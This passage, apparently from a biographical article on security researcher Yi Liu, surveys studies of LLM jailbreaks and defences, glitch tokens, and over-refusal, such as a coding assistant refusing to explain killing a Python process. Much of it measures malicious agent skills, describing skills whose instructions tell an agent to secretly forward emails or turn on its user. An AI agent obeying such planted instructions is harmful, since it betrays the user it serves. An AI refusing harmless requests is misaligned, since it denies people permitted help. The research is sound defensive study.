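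The team extended the question set from the 78-prompt study to 60 questions. This left about 199,000 answers, too many to grade by hand as Liu had done in 2023, so they labelled 1,068 by hand and used those to train a small classifier. The classifier was right 92% of the time, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4.

Liu's earlier collection of hand-written prompts did better than most of the automated attacks. It got prohibited answers to all 60 questions from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and to 50 of them from Llama. Another set of ready-made prompts from other researchers succeeded on all 60 with every model. Two automated methods that use information from inside the model did worse, with success rates of 70% and 55% on Vicuna and 13% and 28% on Llama. The team chose the nine attacks partly because their code was public, and MasterKey was not among them.

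A success rate of 100% means only that each question succeeded at least once in 385 attempts, since the team tried 77 of Liu's prompts five times with each question. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on Vicuna, 22% on GPT-3.5 and only 3% on Llama. The team attributes Llama's resistance to its safety training. Vicuna is a version of Llama with further training, so the difference between the two suggests that later training can weaken a model's safeguards.

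The researchers tested whether each defence could stop attacks without blocking ordinary users, using the attack prompts that had worked and 805 harmless ones. Aegis stopped nearly every attack but also rejected nearly every harmless prompt. OpenAI's moderation tool accepted almost all the harmless prompts but let through between 82% and 93% of the attacks. The best defence was Bergeron, which uses a second language model to check the first. It let through between 11% and 29% of the attacks, depending on the model, and accepted at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Its drawback is the extra computation needed to run the second model. The researchers left out GPT-4 because of the expense and larger open models for lack of resources, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest systems of its time.

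### Glitch tokens

The comparison also showed that a single formatting marker in the input could change the success rate on Llama about fourfold. Liu worked on the related problem of glitch tokens, which make a model misbehave even when nobody is attacking it. For instance, a model asked to repeat one may produce an unrelated word.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), with Liu as second author after Yuxi Li, was presented at the software engineering conference FSE. The researchers inspected 7,895 glitch tokens by hand and sorted them into five types: words run together in unusual ways, meaningless strings of letters, strings of other characters, mixtures of letters and characters, and special tokens.

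A model's glitch tokens depend partly on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. But Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer, had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third. Developers therefore need to test each model separately. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens without retraining the model, by splitting the affected text differently.

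### Alberta and the end of the doctorate

From May to September 2023, Liu was a research intern at the University of Alberta in Canada, where he worked on the testing and security of language models in Lei Ma's Momentum Lab. Ma had co-authored the 2021 web-testing paper. MasterKey and PentestGPT both came out during the internship, though the papers list NTU as Liu's affiliation.

In 2024 he received a Chinese government award for outstanding self-financed students abroad. He finished his doctorate that September and joined Quantstamp in October.

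## Quantstamp, Griffith University and the security of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Quantstamp audits the security of blockchain software. Liu worked there as an AI research engineer on what he calls a "next-generation AI firewall". The term usually means software that screens a language model's inputs and outputs, but Liu gives no details of the product. He also lists a system in which AI agents work out what a security review should cover, audit the code and fuzz it (run it on many automatically varied inputs to see what breaks). He says the work uncovered previously unknown flaws, but doesn't name them.

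It is unclear whether Liu has started at Griffith. In June 2026 his page called him an "incoming" lecturer in the university's School of Information and Communication Technology, and listed Quantstamp as his previous job in one place and his present job in another. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives Griffith as his affiliation, and three of the eight students he lists are there. Neither fact proves that he has started, since researchers sometimes put a new employer on a paper before they arrive. His FSE 2024 and MSR 2025 conference profiles don't resolve the question, as both still place him at NTU. He had already worked with Leo Zhang of Griffith, who co-wrote the HouYi paper and Liu's first study of agent skills.

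Liu says on his own page that Anthropic awarded him two safety bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) in 2025, and that he has found vulnerabilities in the coding agents OpenHands, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), with Liu as corresponding author, gives the second claim some support. It reports that disclosures to the makers of four coding agents led to four confirmed flaws and two fixes.

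He continued to publish with university colleagues while at Quantstamp. The author index *Yi Liu* lists a 2025 paper on "sticky tokens", which are related to glitch tokens and distort how software measures the similarity of two sentences. The team found 868 of them in 40 models. Another 2025 paper presents TombRaider, an automated jailbreak method that succeeded more than 55% of the time even against defences.

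### Refusing harmless requests

One of the jailbreak defences compared in 2024 stopped nearly every attack by rejecting nearly everything. Liu took up this problem, known as over-refusal, with a group at Zhejiang University in China. He lists the group's first author, Haonan Zhang, among his students.

In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding assistant that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process because of the word "kill". They first asked 20 volunteers to judge the questions in existing tests of over-refusal. The volunteers thought about half the supposedly harmless questions in OR-Bench were harmful. The questions in XSTest were mostly harmless, but the test was too easy because three of the five models tried refused none of its harmless questions, and none of the five refused the one about killing a Python process.

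ORFuzz uses fuzzing to find harmless questions that a model refuses. It has a language model rewrite existing questions, tries the new versions on the model under test, and uses the results to improve the next round of rewriting. A separate model, trained on 2,000 examples from the volunteer study, judges whether each question is harmless and whether the reply is a refusal. On average, 6.98% of the generated questions exposed an over-refusal, more than double the rate of the leading alternatives.

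The team collected 1,855 of these questions into a benchmark, and ten models wrongly refused an average of 63.56% of them. Like the 78 jailbreaks of 2023, the questions are proven cases rather than a sample of ordinary use. People also disagree about what is harmless. Half the volunteers saw no harm in a question about making a replica university degree as a prop, while the other half suspected fraud.

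*LLM-VA* tries to reduce jailbreaks and over-refusals together. Each layer of a language model represents the input as a vector, a long list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues looked for one direction among these vectors, v_a, that separates questions the model answers from those it refuses, and another, v_b, that separates harmless questions from harmful ones. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 12 models they examined. A model could therefore contain a clear signal that a question was harmful without that signal affecting whether it answered.

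Earlier methods strengthened or weakened v_a alone, which makes a model more or less willing to answer everything. LLM-VA instead changes the weights W of selected layers to

W′ = W + (k·W·v_b − W·v_a)·v_aᵀ

where k is a constant that puts the two directions on the same scale. Because v_a has length 1, multiplying W′ by v_a gives k·W·v_b. The layer's score for answering thus becomes a multiple of its earlier score for harmlessness. The changes to one layer affect those after it, so the method repeats the process up to 30 times.

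The team reports a score 11.45% higher than the best rival method's on F1, a standard measure that combines two kinds of error. The models kept 95.92% of their performance on ordinary tasks. But the main tests used only questions the original models had handled wrongly, so they don't show how many correct responses the change spoiled. The method also depends on the model's own signal of harm, so a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless might still get through.

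### How an agent skill can do harm

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. A coding agent such as Claude Code first reads only the names and descriptions of the skills a user has installed. When a task matches a skill's description, the agent loads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for.

The scripts run with the user's permissions, so they can read private files, collect passwords and send data over the internet. The written instructions can also do damage, because the agent follows them. One skill that Liu and his co-authors later found contained instructions to copy every email to an attacker and not to mention it. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills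 in the Wild using Attention* that this does not work for skills, because a skill consists of instructions and a malicious instruction sits among many legitimate ones.

Users approve a skill once, usually without reading it, and it can then act without further approval. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people approve and what a skill does. The paper cites a December 2025 demonstration in which the security firm Cato used a skill advertised as a GIF maker to download and run ransomware.

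A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the list offers users little protection. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that in at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools, and the agent can still use all the others. Of 6,061 skills whose settings they could read, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do.

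### The first count: 31,132 skills

In December 2025, about two months after Claude Code added skills, Liu's team downloaded 42,447 of them from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which required a security review. Removing duplicates, near-empty files and skills in other languages left 31,132. The team also had to exclude 7,353 whose source had disappeared, and acknowledges that some of these may have been malicious skills that someone had already caught.

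Their scanner, SkillScan, uses fixed rules to search the code and instructions for risky patterns, such as reading a password file. It also uses LLM-Guard, an open-source tool, to look for signs such as manipulative wording and invisible text. Together, these checks flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then examined each one in full to check whether the pattern was dangerous in context. That left 8,126 skills with at least one vulnerability, or 26.1% of all those scanned.

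Two researchers checked the scanner by labelling 200 other skills by hand, and found 63 vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60, of which 52 were correct, a precision of 52/60 = 86.7%. It missed 11, a recall of 52/63 = 82.5%. The paper's margin of error for precision, 4.7 percentage points, is too small, apparently because it was calculated from all 200 skills. Only the 60 flagged skills count towards precision, and for 60 the same formula gives a range of about 76% to 93%.

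In this study, "vulnerability" covers malware, careless code and anything that could be dangerous if misused. Liu and colleagues write that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which version of a software library it needs, since a later version might be malicious. Tools for security testing are dangerous by design, and the scanner flagged 67.4% of them. Excluding them lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

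Skills that came with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a vulnerability. The paper's wording, "2.12× more likely", exaggerates the difference. About a quarter of all skills were vulnerable, so these odds mean that roughly 40% of skills with scripts were vulnerable, compared with 24% of the rest.

The team found severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills. This figure is better read as the share of skills that most need a closer look, because the team fixed the severity of each pattern in advance and did not judge the intent behind each skill. The severe patterns include downloading a script from the internet and running it, which is also a common way to install legitimate software. In the body of the paper, the definition of severe also covers patterns that create an immediate risk, whatever the skill's author intended.

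Liu and colleagues called for agents to enforce permissions, so that a skill can use only the access it needs, and for marketplaces to vet every skill before publishing it. Pandey and colleagues found that the existing list of tools restricts nothing, which supports the first demand. Others have built on the scanner, whose design *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) calls "foundational" to SkillSpector, a later tool for scanning skills. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues report that they could not find the promised public dataset.

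### The second count: 157 malicious skills

Liu and his co-authors published a follow-up in February 2026 and later revised it. This time they ran the suspicious skills and recorded their behaviour. They used fixed rules to narrow 98,380 skills, collected from the same two marketplaces in January, to 4,287 candidates. Each candidate ran for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment, with fake passwords as bait and no traffic allowed to reach the outside world.

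They counted a skill as malicious only if two of them independently reached that conclusion from the evidence. They confirmed 157 malicious skills. Another 605 raised alarms when run, but most were legitimate tools, such as password managers and penetration-testing programs.

A single actor had published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). These imitated well-known brands and were built from a shared template. It included an assurance that users' credentials would never leave their machine, but it installed code from the attacker's server. The researchers classed attacks like this, which use downloaded code to steal data, as "data thieves" and found 110 of them. They also found 16 "agent hijackers", which use only instructions to try to turn the agent against its user. One hijacker posed as a tool for making AI more truthful. Eight skills used both types of attack.

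The 157 skills contained 632 vulnerabilities, of which 84.2% were in the SKILL.md file and only 8.5% in separate scripts. The researchers concluded that scanners which inspect only code will miss most of the danger. This conclusion is sound but limited, because a SKILL.md file can also contain commands for the agent to run, and only 33.1% of the vulnerabilities were attempts to manipulate the agent through language. The brand imitator accounted for 58.5% of the vulnerabilities, so the percentages largely describe one campaign.

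The team reported all 157 skills, which had been available for up to three months, and the marketplaces removed every one. The team treats the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. This is fairly weak confirmation, since a marketplace that receives a detailed malware report has little reason to keep the skill available while it investigates.

### Why 5.2% became 0.16%

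The 157 skills are 0.16% of the 98,380, about a thirtieth of the 5.2% that the first study described as probably malicious. The two studies used different samples, but their difference in method explains more of the gap. In the second study, the rules alone flagged 4.4% of the skills, close to the earlier figure. Running those skills and examining the evidence by hand reduced the share to 0.16%. According to the second paper, a matching pattern is not enough to show that a skill is malicious, because code that reads credentials or sends data elsewhere often has an innocent purpose.

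The lower figure is a minimum. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the 60-second test, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, and the rest were legitimate security tools. About 4% of the whole collection would be malicious if every dormant trigger hid an attack, and about 0.24% if none did. The study does not establish where the true share falls in this range, and malicious skills that the rules did not flag could raise it.

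### Measurements by other teams

Two other teams, neither including Liu, also had people confirm which skills were malicious. In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, which sells security tools, examined ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Etteib and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, scanned three marketplaces. They reused Liu's classification of attacks and some of his labelled skills, so their work is not wholly independent of his.

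| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's second study | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |

All three counts are minimums. The Snyk team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, and Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms. Snyk's share is higher, probably in part because its data included skills that ClawHub had already removed, while Liu's team could collect only those still available. Snyk also counted copies of the same malicious skill separately. Of the skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 82 hid the attack behind a harmless function, and existing scanners, including SkillSpector, missed most of those.

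Automated scans give higher figures. Pandey and colleagues found that about one in twenty of 6,309 skills scored as malicious or suspicious. This gives only limited support to Liu's 5.2%, because both figures come from automated scans and Pandey's team had not finished manually reviewing the flagged skills. Their sample also does not represent the whole market, since they deliberately left out the most and least popular skills. Their more useful finding may be that seven in ten skills had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading files. A harmless skill with that much access could still cause damage if something went wrong.

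Holzbauer and colleagues in Austria give reason to distrust such verdicts. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub but only 6% on another site. The team examined 2,887 pairs, each made up of a flagged skill and the software project it came from, and checked whether the two fitted together. Only 15 of these pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious, though an attacker who built a convincing project around a skill might pass the check. The team also found 121 skills in seven abandoned projects that an attacker could take over, a danger that no scan of a skill's current contents would reveal.

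Scanners also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (2026) reports that the results of three scanners differed for 23,702 of the 61,990 OpenClaw skills that all three had checked. One scanner, based on a language model, labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

Researchers need a varied collection of known malicious skills to find out which scanners work, and Yi Liu's 157 have limited variety. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalSkillBench* that more than half came from a single campaign. Yang Liu, who supervised Yi Liu's doctorate, is a co-author. The team collected another 703 malicious skills and found them just as repetitive, with 81% from two accounts, so they generated 3,214 more and ran each one to verify that it worked. The share of malicious skills that a given scanner caught varied by up to 66 percentage points between parts of the collection. The best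 scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that relied on malicious code, but did far worse on those that relied on written instructions.
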